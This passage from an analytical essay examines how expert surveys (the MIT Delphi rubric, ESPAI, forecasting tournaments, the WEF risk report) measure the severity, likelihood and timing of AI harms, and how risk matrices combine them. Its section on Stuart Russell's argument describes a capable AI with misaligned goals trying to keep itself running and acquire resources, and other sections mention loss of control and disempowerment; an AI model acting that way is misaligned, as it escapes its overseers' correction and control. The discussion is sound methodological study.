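The five are practically tied on mean severity. They differ more in the chance of catastrophe, but the intervals overlap a lot. The intervals show how much the average might change with a different group of similar experts, not how far the experts might be from the truth, so they would be narrow even if everyone were wrong in the same direction.

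Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. The 10% threshold is only a reference level, and Saeri and colleagues warn that small changes to the rubric could move a risk across it. For example, the estimate for false information is above 10%, but its interval extends below 10%.

It is tempting to conclude that at least one catastrophe is almost certain. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

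$$1 - 0.9^{18} \approx 85\%$$

The risks aren't independent. One engineered pandemic could count under both "weapons & cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities", and the study didn't ask how likely at least one catastrophe was.

Pragmatic mitigations lowered the mean severity of every risk by 0.36 to 0.53 points. The chance of catastrophe fell to 12% for dangerous capabilities and for weapons & cyberattacks, 11% for power centralization and 7% for competitive dynamics. Environmental harm (12%) and inequality & unemployment (11%) also stayed above 10%, and no risk fell below 5%.

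The largest falls were among risks that started high. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may think these risks are easier to reduce, that work on them may already be under way, or that they simply had further to fall. The last reason can't fully explain the pattern, because power centralization started higher than competitive dynamics but fell by 7 points rather than 10. Experts seem to think it is easier to slow a race between developers than to reverse a concentration of power. One expert suggested in the written comments that developers could cheaply set up a shared insurance company and police one another through it. Another called power centralization "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk".

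The size of the falls is harder to interpret, because one expert may have pictured voluntary safety tests and another strict regulation. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description short, because a detail such as a percentage of GDP might have anchored the answers. Asking the same person about both scenarios also encourages a lower answer for the one with mitigations. One expert noticed that their answers had shifted by about 5 percentage points, and wondered how much bias there was in picking "a round number like 5-10%".

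### Gaps between the levels

On the financial scale, "severe" ends at $10 billion and "catastrophic" starts at $100 billion, so a $50 billion loss fits neither level. Property damage has the same gap. One expert asked in the comments which category to use for losses of this size.

The gap appeared during pilot testing. "Catastrophic" originally started at $10 billion, but the six experts who tested the survey thought this was too low, and some risks already do more damage than that every year. Saeri and colleagues raised the threshold to $100 billion and left the top of "severe" where it was. They say a sixth level would have made the task harder, but they could have closed the gap by extending "severe" to $100 billion instead.

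Some other boundaries are unclear. "Casualties" can include injured people, so an accident that seriously injures 50 people and kills nobody could be "minor" or "substantial". For human rights, both of those levels involve "thousands" of people and "severe" starts at hundreds of thousands, so it is unclear how to rate a violation affecting 50,000 people.

The lowest levels are clearly defined but hardly usable. AI fraud would count as "negligible" financial harm only if it cost the whole world less than $10,000 over five years. One expert pointed out that a lawyer who submits a brief with invented content could exceed that limit in a single case. Others gave few or no points to the bottom levels because AI had already contributed to deaths. Thresholds this low make sense for classifying one incident, but not for a global risk. Experts then have only three levels to cover everything from a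 single death to human extinction. The low thresholds also raise the averages, because anyone who rules out levels 1 and 2 can't give a mean below 3.

### What to count as harm

The rubric doesn't specify whether the $100 billion refers to losses from one event or total losses over five years. In their comments, some experts treat $20 billion a year as the threshold for catastrophe, which adds up to $100 billion over five years, and one concludes that AI financial scams have already passed it. An expert who had a single event in mind would look for something on the scale of Hurricane Katrina, which did about $125 billion of damage in 2005. Two experts who expect the same losses from scams could therefore give very different ratings, with one putting all 100 points on "catastrophic" and the other almost none.

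It is also unclear whether benefits should offset losses. One expert calculated that if a million software engineers who earn $100,000 a year lost their jobs for a year, this would count as a catastrophe, because they would lose $100 billion in income. The expert noted that this could happen in a future that goes well overall.

Another expert asked what the harm should be compared with. Some formulas for estimating kidney function overestimate it in certain groups of patients, who are then less likely to get a transplant and more likely to die waiting for one. If the alternative is an expensive blood test that these patients' insurance doesn't cover, it is hard to say how many of these deaths the formula causes.

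Experts also had to decide how much of a harm to blame on AI. The comments cite the war in Ukraine as evidence for three risks: disinformation, the loss of a shared reality, and dangerous capabilities. AI is responsible for only part of the war's deaths and costs, and the rubric has no rule for estimating that share. Saeri and colleagues selected the published comments as examples, so we can't tell how many experts reasoned in each of these ways.

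### Different routes to "catastrophic"

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary for general readers, leads with the finding that 18 of 24 risks carry at least a 10% probability of "catastrophic outcomes". The summary explains that these include huge financial losses or a collapse of democratic norms, as well as the million deaths that many readers will picture. The experts never reported which of these they had in mind.

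Because experts must use the highest level reached in any area, the chance of catastrophe is the chance that at least one of the ten areas reaches level 5. Suppose an expert sees a 2% chance that cyberattacks and weapons will kill over a million people, a 10% chance that they will cause over $100 billion in losses, and a 3% chance that they will lead to authoritarian lock-in. If no two of these can happen together, the expert should put 15 points on "catastrophic". If the deaths and the lock-in would happen only alongside the financial loss, the expert should put 10 points on it. A reader who takes either figure as the chance of over a million deaths overstates that chance at least fivefold.

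This would be less of a problem if the thresholds in each row were about equally bad. Saeri and colleagues doubt that they are, and suggest that authoritarian lock-in might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million. Deaths and money are easier to compare, because dividing one threshold by the other gives an implied value for each death:

| Boundary | Deaths | Financial loss | Loss per death |
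|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom of "substantial" | 1 | $1 million | $1 million |
| Top of "substantial" | 99 | $100 million | About $1 million |
| Top of "severe" | 1 million | $10 billion | $10,000 |
| Bottom of "catastrophic" | 1 million | $100 billion | $100,000 |

A death is therefore worth a hundred times as much at the top of "substantial" as at the top of "severe". All of these values are low compared with the more than $10 million per death that US agencies use to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. At $10 million per death, a $100 billion loss is equivalent to 10,000 deaths, a toll the rubric classes as only "severe". Hurricane Katrina killed fewer than 2,000 people but would count as a catastrophe because of the damage it did.

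The column for democratic norms has a similar problem. It lists election interference as "minor", the same level as a financial loss of at most $1 million. Many experts would surely consider a rigged national election worse than that, so they had to choose between the rubric and their own judgement.

These differences could change which risks rank highest. A risk that mainly costs money can reach level 5 more easily than one that mainly kills people. Saeri and colleagues point out that experts may find the thresholds easier to picture for security risks than for gradual social change. Asking for a separate distribution in every area would have multiplied the work by ten. Asking each expert which area had led them to put points on "catastrophic" would have taken less work.

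### Why the ratings of harm to AI systems failed

One of the 24 risks, "AI welfare and rights", concerns the treatment of AI systems that might be sentient. None of the rubric's ten areas covers harm to an AI system. Experts were instructed to use the column for human and civil rights and "adjust for AI systems where appropriate", but many found this difficult.

The comments suggest that experts were answering different questions. One, considering harm to AI systems, was more than 99.999% sure that the risk amounted to nothing, but thought that if AI systems could suffer, their suffering might be many orders of magnitude worse than that of all factory farming. Another, considering mainly harm to humans, thought that current systems very probably can't be harmed, and expected most harm to come from people making bad decisions because they wrongly believe the systems can be.

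Saeri and colleagues left the AI welfare ratings out of their main figures and warned readers not to take the low scores as evidence that the risk is unimportant. But they still included AI welfare when they stated that all 24 risks have at least a 5% chance of catastrophe, a claim that would be safer if limited to the other 23.

### Why the tournament's forecasts were lower

Saeri and colleagues report that forecasting tournaments produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030. The MIT figure of 21.5% for dangerous capabilities is about 60 times the highest of these. But a catastrophe in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament meant about 800 million deaths, 800 times the threshold in the rubric.

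Going from 1 million to 800 million deaths takes nearly three tenfold increases. For the death toll alone to explain a fall in probability from 21.5% to 0.35%, each tenfold increase in deaths would have to cut the probability to about a quarter, which is steep but believable. To explain a fall to 0.01%, each tenfold increase would have to cut it to about a fourteenth, which is harder to believe.

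The studies differ in more than the death toll. An MIT expert could also rate a harm "catastrophic" because of financial losses or a surveillance state, neither of which counted in the tournament. The MIT figures are means and the tournament's are medians, and on ESPAI's broad extinction question the mean was about three times the median. The respondents in the two studies might therefore disagree much less about the future than the figures suggest.

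Saeri and colleagues also write that their estimates are within an order of magnitude of those on forecasting platforms. The question they cite, from the platform Metaculus, is whether AI will cause 1,000 deaths or a $200 billion loss. Its threshold is a thousandth of theirs for deaths but twice theirs for financial loss, so a similar probability is only weak support for their estimates.

### What a mean level hides

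Two experts can agree on the mean severity of a risk and disagree completely about the danger:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Mean | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0% |
| Second expert | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 3 | 50% |

If the harm is financial, the first expert expects a loss of at most $100 million. The second sees an even chance of a loss of at least $100 billion, so the expected loss is at least $50 billion, or at least 500 times as much. The mean does not reflect this difference because it treats every step on the scale as equal, while most of the financial thresholds rise a hundredfold from one level to the next.

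In a milder case from the real results, dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics both have a mean of 3.49, but experts gave dangerous capabilities a chance of catastrophe almost 5 percentage points higher. They must have put more points on the middle levels for competitive dynamics.

Changes in the mean are just as ambiguous. Moving 10 percentage points from "catastrophic" to "negligible" lowers the mean by 0.4, about as much as mitigations did for a typical risk. Moving 40 percentage points from "severe" to "substantial" lowers it by the same amount but leaves the chance of catastrophe unchanged. Saeri and colleagues avoid much of this problem by plotting the full distribution for each risk beside the chance of catastrophe.

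### ESPAI's five outcomes

ESPAI also asks respondents to spread 100% over five levels, but its levels run from good to bad and apply to AI as a whole. Respondents assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist and give probabilities for its overall impact on humanity "in the long run". The levels are "extremely good" (for example, because human flourishing grows rapidly), "on balance good", "more or less neutral", "on balance bad" and "extremely bad" (for example, human extinction).

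Grace and colleagues report the results for 2022 and 2023 and compare them with the 2016 round and the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues:

| | 2016 | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median for "extremely good" | 20% | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Median for "extremely bad" | 5% | 2% | 5% | 5% |
| Mean for "extremely bad" | – | – | 14% | 9% |
| Gave "extremely bad" at least 10% | – | – | 48% | 38% |

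AI Impacts' announcement of the 2024 round gives no figures for this question.

Between 2022 and 2023, the mean probability for "extremely bad" fell by about a third, while the median stayed at 5%, a round number that many respondents choose.

The format also shows whether people who expect a good outcome still see a chance of an extremely bad one, and vice versa. A question only about whether AI would be good or bad for humanity would miss this. In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of these optimists gave "extremely bad" at least a 5% chance. Among the pessimists, 59% gave "extremely good" at least a 5% chance.

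Müller and Bostrom's respondents put the chance of a bad result at about one in three. That figure combines "bad" and "extremely bad", so it isn't comparable with the 9% or 14% in the table.

#### What respondents meant by "extremely bad"

ESPAI gives no criteria for what counts as each of its five outcomes. It offers human extinction as an example of "extremely bad", but respondents had to decide for themselves what else belonged in that category. Two respondents could therefore disagree about whether a permanent worldwide dictatorship is "extremely bad" or "on balance bad".

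Grace and colleagues suggest that most respondents had extinction or permanent disempowerment in mind, because the answers were close to those for the direct questions about these outcomes. Katja Grace is more cautious in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, where she says it is unclear how much of the probability is for literal extinction and that there is some evidence the share is low. Some respondents wrote about other disasters in their comments, and in her experience AI researchers often worry more about those. She adds that "extinction" may bring different causes to mind than "disempowerment" does.

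The 2023 answers are slightly odd. If extinction and permanent disempowerment are both extremely bad, an extremely bad outcome should be at least as likely as extinction or disempowerment. Yet 38% of respondents gave an "extremely bad" outcome a probability of at least 10%, while 47% gave extinction or disempowerment at least 10% on the broad question. The mean probabilities were 9% and 16.2%, respectively. The difference is more surprising because the "extremely bad" question assumed that high-level machine intelligence will exist, which should have raised the answers.

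The answer formats may be partly responsible. Someone who has no idea can write 50% in a blank box, but would naturally give each outcome 20% when asked to divide 100% among five. Some respondents may also think that humans could lose control of their future and still live well, so they wouldn't call disempowerment extremely bad.

#### Comparing ESPAI with the MIT Delphi

The two studies can seem to contradict each other. MIT's experts estimated a 21.5% chance of catastrophe by 2030 from dangerous capabilities alone, while ESPAI respondents gave a mean 9% chance of an extremely bad outcome, with no time limit.

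ESPAI asks about the overall impact of AI, so benefits can outweigh harms, while the MIT rubric lists only harms. If AI put a million software engineers out of work and also cured most cancers, an MIT expert could count the lost income as a catastrophe, but an ESPAI respondent could call the result extremely good. Even if a disaster killed two million people, a respondent who expected centuries of prosperity afterwards might not call the long-run outcome bad. "Catastrophic" in the MIT study and "extremely bad" in ESPAI therefore cover very different amounts of harm.

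### Weak responses to the number of victims

Severity ratings are useful only if they depend on the size of the harm, and experiments suggest that people's answers often depend on it only weakly. In the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much they would pay to stop migrating birds from drowning in ponds of waste oil. Different groups read that 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds were dying each year. Their average answers were $80, $78 and $88, so a hundredfold increase in deaths raised the average by only 10%.

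The economist Michael Hanemann objected that the groups had also read what share of the bird population was dying, and that even the largest number was only about 2% of it. The three problems may have looked equally small to some respondents. That could explain part of the result, but it also suggests that people paid more attention to the share than to the number.

David Fetherstonhaugh, Paul Slovic and colleagues found a similar pattern for human lives in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (1997). They asked how many lives a medical research institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 when a disease threatened 15,000 people and 100,000 when it threatened 290,000. Each life therefore counted for about a tenth as much toward the same grant when more people were in danger.

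This is a serious problem for ESPAI's concern scale, because respondents have to weigh the number of victims themselves. A researcher might call a harm "substantial" whether it would kill ten thousand people or ten million. The MIT rubric partly avoids the problem, because experts judge only how likely each level is, not how much worse one is than another. They also see all five levels together, whereas each group in the bird study saw only one number.

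Experts could still give nearly the same probability for any very large threshold, since it is hard to picture the difference between a $10 billion loss and a $100 billion one. After the pilot, Saeri and colleagues had two versions of the financial threshold, one ten times the other, and could have tested this by giving each version to a random half of the experts. If the two halves had given nearly the same answers, the 10% and 20% figures would mean little more than that experts saw a real chance of something terrible.

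Averaging the levels makes the result insensitive to the number of deaths again, even if the experts answered carefully. On the five-point scale, a million deaths scores only one point higher than 99 deaths, and human extinction scores the same as two million deaths.

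## Separating how soon from how bad

A rating of "catastrophic" doesn't show whether a respondent expects the catastrophe next year or in 2060. Surveys can ask about timing in three ways. They can fix a period and ask for a probability: "How likely is it that an AI-assisted attack will cut off power to a million people within ten years?" They can fix a probability and ask for a date: "In how many years will there be an even chance that such an attack has happened?" Or they can ask directly how urgent the problem is, for example by asking how valuable it would be to work on it now.

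| Survey question | What it fixes | What respondents give |
|---|---|---|
| MIT Delphi, 24 risks | 2025 to 2030 | Probability of each severity level |
| ESPAI, one version of the extinction question | Next 100 years | Probability |
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | By 2100 | Probability |
| ESPAI, AI milestones (half of respondents) | Usually 10, 20 and 50 years | Probability |
| ESPAI, AI milestones (other half) | 10%, 50% and 90% | Number of years |
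| Müller and Bostrom, high-level machine intelligence | 10%, 50% and 90% | Year |
| ESPAI, Russell's argument | "Today" | Value of working on the problem |

All the questions that ask for dates are about what AI will be able to do. Dates are harder to give for harms because many may never happen. Someone who gives an AI-caused blackout a 5% chance of ever happening can't name a year by which it is as likely as not to have happened.

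The analyst then has to turn "never" into a number, and in 2023 Grace and colleagues used 100 million years. This hardly affects the median but greatly inflates the mean. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports the raw answers on "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The median estimate of the time until this had an even chance of happening was 70 years, and the mean was about 784,000 years. Three answers of "never" among the roughly 390 people who received this version of the question would be enough to produce such a mean.

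### How the horizon changes a probability

Probabilities for different periods aren't comparable until somebody converts them to the same period. The simplest conversion assumes a constant hazard, which means that the harm is equally likely to strike in any year, provided it hasn't happened already. If the yearly hazard is $h$, the probability that the harm has happened by the end of year $T$ is

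$$P(T) = 1 - e^{-hT}$$

ESPAI's median answer for extinction or similar disempowerment within 100 years was 5%. If the risk were the same every year, that would mean about a 0.05% chance each year and only a 0.26% chance within the first five years.

Suppose a harm has a 12% chance of happening within five years, which is close to several of the MIT Delphi's estimates for a catastrophe. The chance of avoiding it for five years is 88%. A century contains twenty such periods, so the chance of avoiding it for 100 years is $0.88^{20}$, or about 8%. The harm therefore has about a 92% chance of happening within 100 years.

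| Original answer | Within 5 years | Within 30 years | Within 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% within 100 years | 0.26% | 1.5% | 5% |
| 12% within 5 years | 12% | 54% | 92% |

Over the same five years, the harm rated at 12% is 47 times as likely as the harm rated at 5%. A reader who saw only the percentages, without their time horizons, would think it a little more than twice as likely.

### Why AI risk may not have a constant hazard

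The constant hazard is only an illustration. If it were true, every harm with a yearly hazard above zero would be certain to happen eventually. ESPAI's respondents don't seem to think extinction is certain to happen eventually, since those asked about all future time gave the same median (5%) as those asked about the next 100 years.

The hazard might rise, because AI systems that can't cause a particular harm today may be able to in a few years. It could also rise suddenly if AI speeds up AI research. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon progress as much in two years as it did in the six from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among specialists in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters. The report adds that decades of progress could happen in years if each advance also makes the next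 one easier. A hazard calculated from the recent past would then be far too low.

It might also fall if grid operators improve their defences, or if most of the danger comes during a few years when AI is powerful but people haven't yet learned to control it.

Even a respondent who expects no change in the world may not assume a constant hazard. Suppose someone thinks there is a 12% chance that current methods of controlling AI are fundamentally flawed. They expect disaster within five years if the methods are flawed, and never if the methods work. This person should answer 12% for both five years and 100 years, but the formula would convert their five-year answer into 92% for 100 years.

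ESPAI has two questions that allow a rough test, because each asked the same people about two periods. Respondents assumed that high-level machine intelligence would exist, which ESPAI defines as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then gave the probability of two further developments:

| After high-level machine intelligence | Median for 2 years | Median for 30 years | What a constant hazard would give for 30 years |
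|---|---|---|---|
| Technological progress speeds up dramatically, e.g. tenfold | 20% | 80% | 96% |
| Machines are vastly better than humans at all professions | 10% | 60% | 79% |

In both cases the thirty-year answer is lower than the two-year answer would imply. For the speed-up, the medians imply that the yearly chance of it happening, if it hasn't already, falls by more than half after the first two years. These questions concern progress rather than harm, but they suggest that an analyst can't safely convert researchers' answers from one horizon to another.

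Respondents may also not have thought carefully about the periods. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) argues that machines able to do everything better than people would be vastly better from the start, so a 10% chance after two years "makes zero sense". He may be right about the machines, but the answers don't contradict the definitions, because a machine slightly better than people at every task counts as high-level machine intelligence without being vastly better at anything.

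The formula fits ESPAI's combined forecasts better. These give a 10% chance of full automation of labor by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116, which is almost exactly what a constant hazard would give. But the combined forecast averages forecasts from people with very different expectations, so its shape may not match what any of them believes.

The safest solution is for surveys to ask about more than one time horizon. If the MIT experts had also given probabilities for thirty years, readers could compare their answers with a thirty-year forecast without using a formula.

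### Fixed years against fixed probabilities

ESPAI's framing experiment shows that timing answers also depend on which quantity the survey fixes. In 2023, 837 respondents gave the probability of high-level machine intelligence within 10, 20 and 40 years, and 875 gave the number of years until it had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. (For this milestone the longest period was 40 years instead of 50, because of an old mistake that the designers kept for consistency.) Adamczewski gives the median answers:

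| Probability of high-level machine intelligence | Fixed years | Fixed probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Within 10 years | Within 5 years |
| 30% | Within 20 years | Not asked |
| 50% | Within 40 years | Within 20 years |
| 90% | Not asked | Within 50 years |

For a date 20 years ahead, the typical answer was 30% in one group and 50% in the other. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers, then averaged the curves to get the published figures for a 50% chance, which were 34 years and 17 years. The raw medians also differ by a factor of two, so the curve fitting didn't cause the gap.

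The effect also appears in forecasts of smaller milestones, such as when machines could do the job of a retail salesperson. When respondents were asked for the probability by fixed years, the median answer was a 50% chance by 2043. When they were asked for the year that matched a fixed probability, about 85% expected a 50% chance by 2043 or earlier.

The experiment doesn't show which format is more accurate. Grace and colleagues say they don't know and weight the two equally. Perhaps people take the years on the form as a hint that the wait will be long, as the Germans in Schwarz's study took the middle of a list as normal. Or perhaps the fixed-probabilities group first named an early date for a 10% chance, then didn't move far enough beyond it for a 50% chance.

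Whatever the reason for the experiment's result, the same effect may distort ratings of how soon harms will occur. Suppose one survey asks for the probability of a blackout within 20 years, and another asks for the year by which an engineered pandemic becomes as likely as not. The pandemic could look twice as close even if researchers expect both at the same time. A survey that compares harms should therefore use the same format for all of them. To report actual dates, a survey should use both formats and publish the results separately, so that readers can see how much the dates depend on the format.

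Adamczewski says purists might call expert opinion on these dates "undefined or unstable", but he still prefers to combine the formats because readers need a usable result. Combining them is reasonable if surveys also report the gap between the formats, but a single date for an AI harm would suggest more precision than researchers have.

#### Tasks or occupations

Wording produced an even larger gap. Some ESPAI respondents forecast when machines could do every task, and others when machines could do every occupation. The combined forecast for an even chance was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, even though an occupation consists of tasks.

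Grace and colleagues don't know why answers to the two questions differ. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations followed questions about specific jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, which may have reminded people of obstacles.

Readers often see only one of these dates. Adamczewski looked at 20 works that cite the survey and found that seven reported at least one of the two forecasts. Six of those seven gave only the forecast for tasks, which makes advanced AI, and any harm that depends on it, seem about seventy years closer than the other forecast would.

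### Important, but not more valuable to work on today

ESPAI comes closest to asking about urgency directly in its questions on an argument by Stuart Russell, which the survey quoted at some length. Russell is concerned about machines that are very good at making decisions but whose goals don't quite match human values. If a goal depends on only some features of the world, a machine pursuing it will often push the other features to extremes, even if people care about them. Russell adds that a sufficiently capable system would try to keep itself running and acquire resources, because both help it complete its task.

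Respondents answered three questions about this problem, each on a five-point scale. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives the full results:

| Question | Lowest | Low | Middle | High | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the problem important? | 5% | 9% | 32% | 41% | 13% |
| How valuable is it to work on today, compared with other problems in AI? | 8% | 22% | 39% | 22% | 9% |
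| How hard is it, compared with other problems in AI? | 3% | 10% | 30% | 36% | 21% |

Most respondents (54%) chose one of the top two levels for the problem's importance, but only 31% did so for the value of working on it today. Another 30% thought working on it today was less valuable than other work.

Respondents may have considered the danger serious but distant, but the questions can't establish this, because the value of working on a problem depends on more than how soon the danger will arrive. A researcher might expect the danger within ten years and still prefer other work, because they think the problem is too hard to make progress on or that better tools will soon make it easier. This is plausible because many respondents rated the problem as harder than others.

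The scales may also exaggerate the contrast, because the question about value, unlike the one about importance, compares the problem with other problems in AI. Someone who thinks that this problem and nine others in AI are all very important should answer "very important" to the question about importance and "as valuable" to the one about value.

Support for action was much stronger on another ESPAI question, where 70% said society should prioritise AI safety research "more" or "much more" than it does now. This is consistent with the 31%, since the comparison is with current efforts rather than with other research. The form's examples of safety research were also much broader than Russell's problem, and included policy research and methods for making AI easier to understand.

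Grace and colleagues write that respondents rated Russell's problem as more "urgent" in 2022 than in 2016, which treats the value of working on it today as urgency. A more direct measure would need two estimates, one for when the harm could happen and one for how long prevention would take:

$$\text{time to spare} = \text{years until the harm} - \text{years needed to prevent it}$$

A more distant harm can be more urgent if it takes longer to prevent. If a blackout is 19 years away and grid operators need five years to prepare, they can wait 14 years before starting. If a loss of control over AI is 24 years away but a solution would take 25 years of research, that research should have started a year ago. A survey that asked both how far away a harm is and how long it would take to address could also show whether two researchers disagree about the danger or about how quickly people could deal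 with it.

### Severity over two years and ten

The World Economic Forum's risk survey mixes timing with severity. For the *Global Risks Report 2026*, more than 1,300 people rated the likely impact of 33 global risks from 1 to 7, once for the next two years and once for the next ten. They came from business, government, universities, international organisations and civil society, and most are not AI researchers. The results therefore show how a broad group of leaders and specialists compares AI with dangers such as war and extreme weather.

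"Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" ranked 30th over two years and fifth over ten, the largest rise of any risk. "Misinformation and disinformation", a separate item on the Forum's list that need not involve AI, ranked second over two years and fourth over ten.

If respondents had rated only how bad each harm would be if it happened, changing the period should have made little difference. A rise of 25 places suggests that many also considered whether AI would do serious harm so soon. The wording encourages this, because the "likely" impact of a harm depends on how likely the harm is. Until its 2021 report, the Forum asked about likelihood and impact separately.

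Asking about two periods still helps readers separate current harms from later ones. ESPAI's concern ratings cover one thirty-year period, so readers can't tell a harm that is already here from one that respondents expect in the 2040s. They can roughly tell from the Forum's two rankings, where false information looks like a problem now and later, and AI in general looks like a problem for later.

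However, AI's rise in the ranking could mean that respondents expect a sudden disaster in the 2030s, or that they expect moderate harms such as job losses to build up. AI would also climb the ranking if its score stayed the same and the scores of other risks fell. To separate these possibilities, the survey would have to ask for the probability of a specified level of harm in each period, as the MIT Delphi did for one period.

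### Whether distant catastrophes crowd out present harms

Some critics worry about the effect of publishing survey results that show researchers take a distant catastrophe seriously. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, argued that talk of extinction suits technology companies and hinders regulation of the harms AI is already causing. Tim van Erven objected to ESPAI on similar grounds. Katja Grace replied that different concerns add together, which assumes that people can worry about one danger without worrying less about another.

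Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this assumption on the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, they randomly assigned participants to read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society, such as bias, or emphasised its benefits. Participants then rated their concern about various risks.

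Headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophe but not less concerned about immediate harms, which worried them much more to begin with. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the critics' argument, that frightening headlines distract people from present harms.

Hoes and Gilardi's experiments are weaker evidence on the question that matters most for policy, which is whether attention to future AI risks takes time and money away from present harms. People can rate every danger as highly concerning, but parliaments and research funders have to make trade-offs. A parliament that spends a month on rules for hypothetical future systems has a month less for rules about automated hiring, and a research funder has a fixed budget. The experiments don't cover such decisions. They also measured concern soon after people read a few headlines, whereas the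 critics are worried about years of news coverage.

The experiments also do not show how AI researchers respond. ESPAI's public data would allow a rough check. If the respondents most concerned about AI systems with the wrong goals were less concerned than others about bias, concern about one might reduce concern about the other. If they were also more concerned about bias, that would favour Grace's view, although it could also mean that some people tick "extreme" more readily.

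The dispute is partly about timing and partly about values. Someone who expects a catastrophe in five years has no reason to call it a distraction from the present. Someone who expects it in a century might still want to prevent it now if they care about future people as much as living ones. Asking critics and supporters when they expect a catastrophe, as well as what they prioritize, would help show whether they disagree about timing or values.

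### A forecast of mathematical progress, checked against events

Forecasts of AI catastrophes are hard to check, but ESPAI's forecasts of AI's abilities are easier. One milestone that the designers added in 2023 concerns famous unsolved problems in mathematics. According to the appendix to Grace and colleagues, an AI receives a list of long-unsolved problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems or those in a book on the subject, and has to "solve one without more input from humans."

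The Millennium Prize problems are seven mathematical questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. Grace and colleagues report that the combined forecast gave AI an even chance of solving a problem like these within 27 years, by 2050. This was the most distant forecast for any of the survey's 39 tasks. Respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years earlier.

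On 20 November 2026, three years after the survey, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed and one of the seven problems. He had found the proof with Claude, Anthropic's AI, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

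If this counts, it came about 24 years before the forecast date, and even before the date forecast for the novel. The forecast could still have been reasonable, because a 50% chance by 2050 leaves some chance of an early success. If the yearly chance of reaching a milestone stays constant until it happens, a 50% chance within 27 years implies about a 7% chance within the first three. One such surprise could be bad luck, but Todd compared forecasts with recent AI progress and found that experts had underestimated its pace more generally.

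#### Whether human guidance matters

Taken literally, the wording allows humans to supply only the list of problems. Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge's account, in which he also guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof therefore doesn't meet the description on this reading.

But the survey asked when the task would be feasible, meaning that a lab with ample resources could get an AI to do it within a year if it chose to, even if no lab had done so. Whether this case meets the milestone therefore depends on whether Claude, or a system Anthropic could build within a year, would have found a proof without Alpöge's guidance. Nobody can rerun the attempt fairly, since any new system might learn from the published proof. Solving another long-standing problem would also meet the milestone.

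Even on the strict reading, the forecast looks much too late. It would be about right only if AI needed another 25 years to replace one mathematician's guidance, which is hard to believe when the AI was already ahead of him by the end.

The date can depend heavily on how the question is worded. A similar Metaculus question, *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), requires an AI "operating independently" and a proof published in a peer-reviewed mathematics journal. Its 17 forecasters gave a median date of December 2035. Journals can take years to review a long proof, so an AI could meet ESPAI's description well before it meets Metaculus'.

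Whether an AI needs human guidance matters a great deal in scenarios where it acts against everyone's wishes. It matters much less for misuse, because a criminal who guides an AI through an attack on a power grid can cause the same blackout as an AI that needs no help. A forecast of what AI can do "without more input from humans" could therefore be years too late as a warning about misuse.

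## Combining likelihood and severity into one ranking

Analysts often combine likelihood and severity into one ranking because a government with a limited budget needs to know which harms to deal with first. They can score each harm's likelihood and severity, then multiply the two scores. They can place each harm in a risk matrix, a grid that assigns a priority to each pairing of a likelihood category with a severity category. Or they can estimate the probability of each possible amount of damage and calculate the expected loss.

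### Multiplying category scores

Suppose a survey scores both likelihood and severity from 1 to 5, and two harms come out like this:

| Harm | Likelihood score | Severity score | Product | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% chance of 10 deaths | 5 | 2 | 10 | 9 |
| 15% chance of a million deaths | 2 | 5 | 10 | 150,000 |

The first harm is six times as likely as the second, but the second would kill 100,000 times as many people, so it has over 16,000 times as many expected deaths. Both ratios become 5 to 2 in the scores, so the products are equal. Multiplying the scores treats them as amounts, but they are only ordinal.

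The ranking can even depend on which end of the scale gets the 1. Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel reviewed 30 papers that recommend risk matrices to the oil and gas industry. According to JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* (2014), a trade journal's summary of their work, 25 of the papers gave higher scores to worse risks and five gave them lower scores. An example shows why this matters:

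| Harm | If 5 is worst | If 1 is worst |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain, negligible damage | 5 × 1 = 5 | 1 × 5 = 5 |
| Unlikely, substantial damage | 2 × 3 = 6 | 4 × 3 = 12 |

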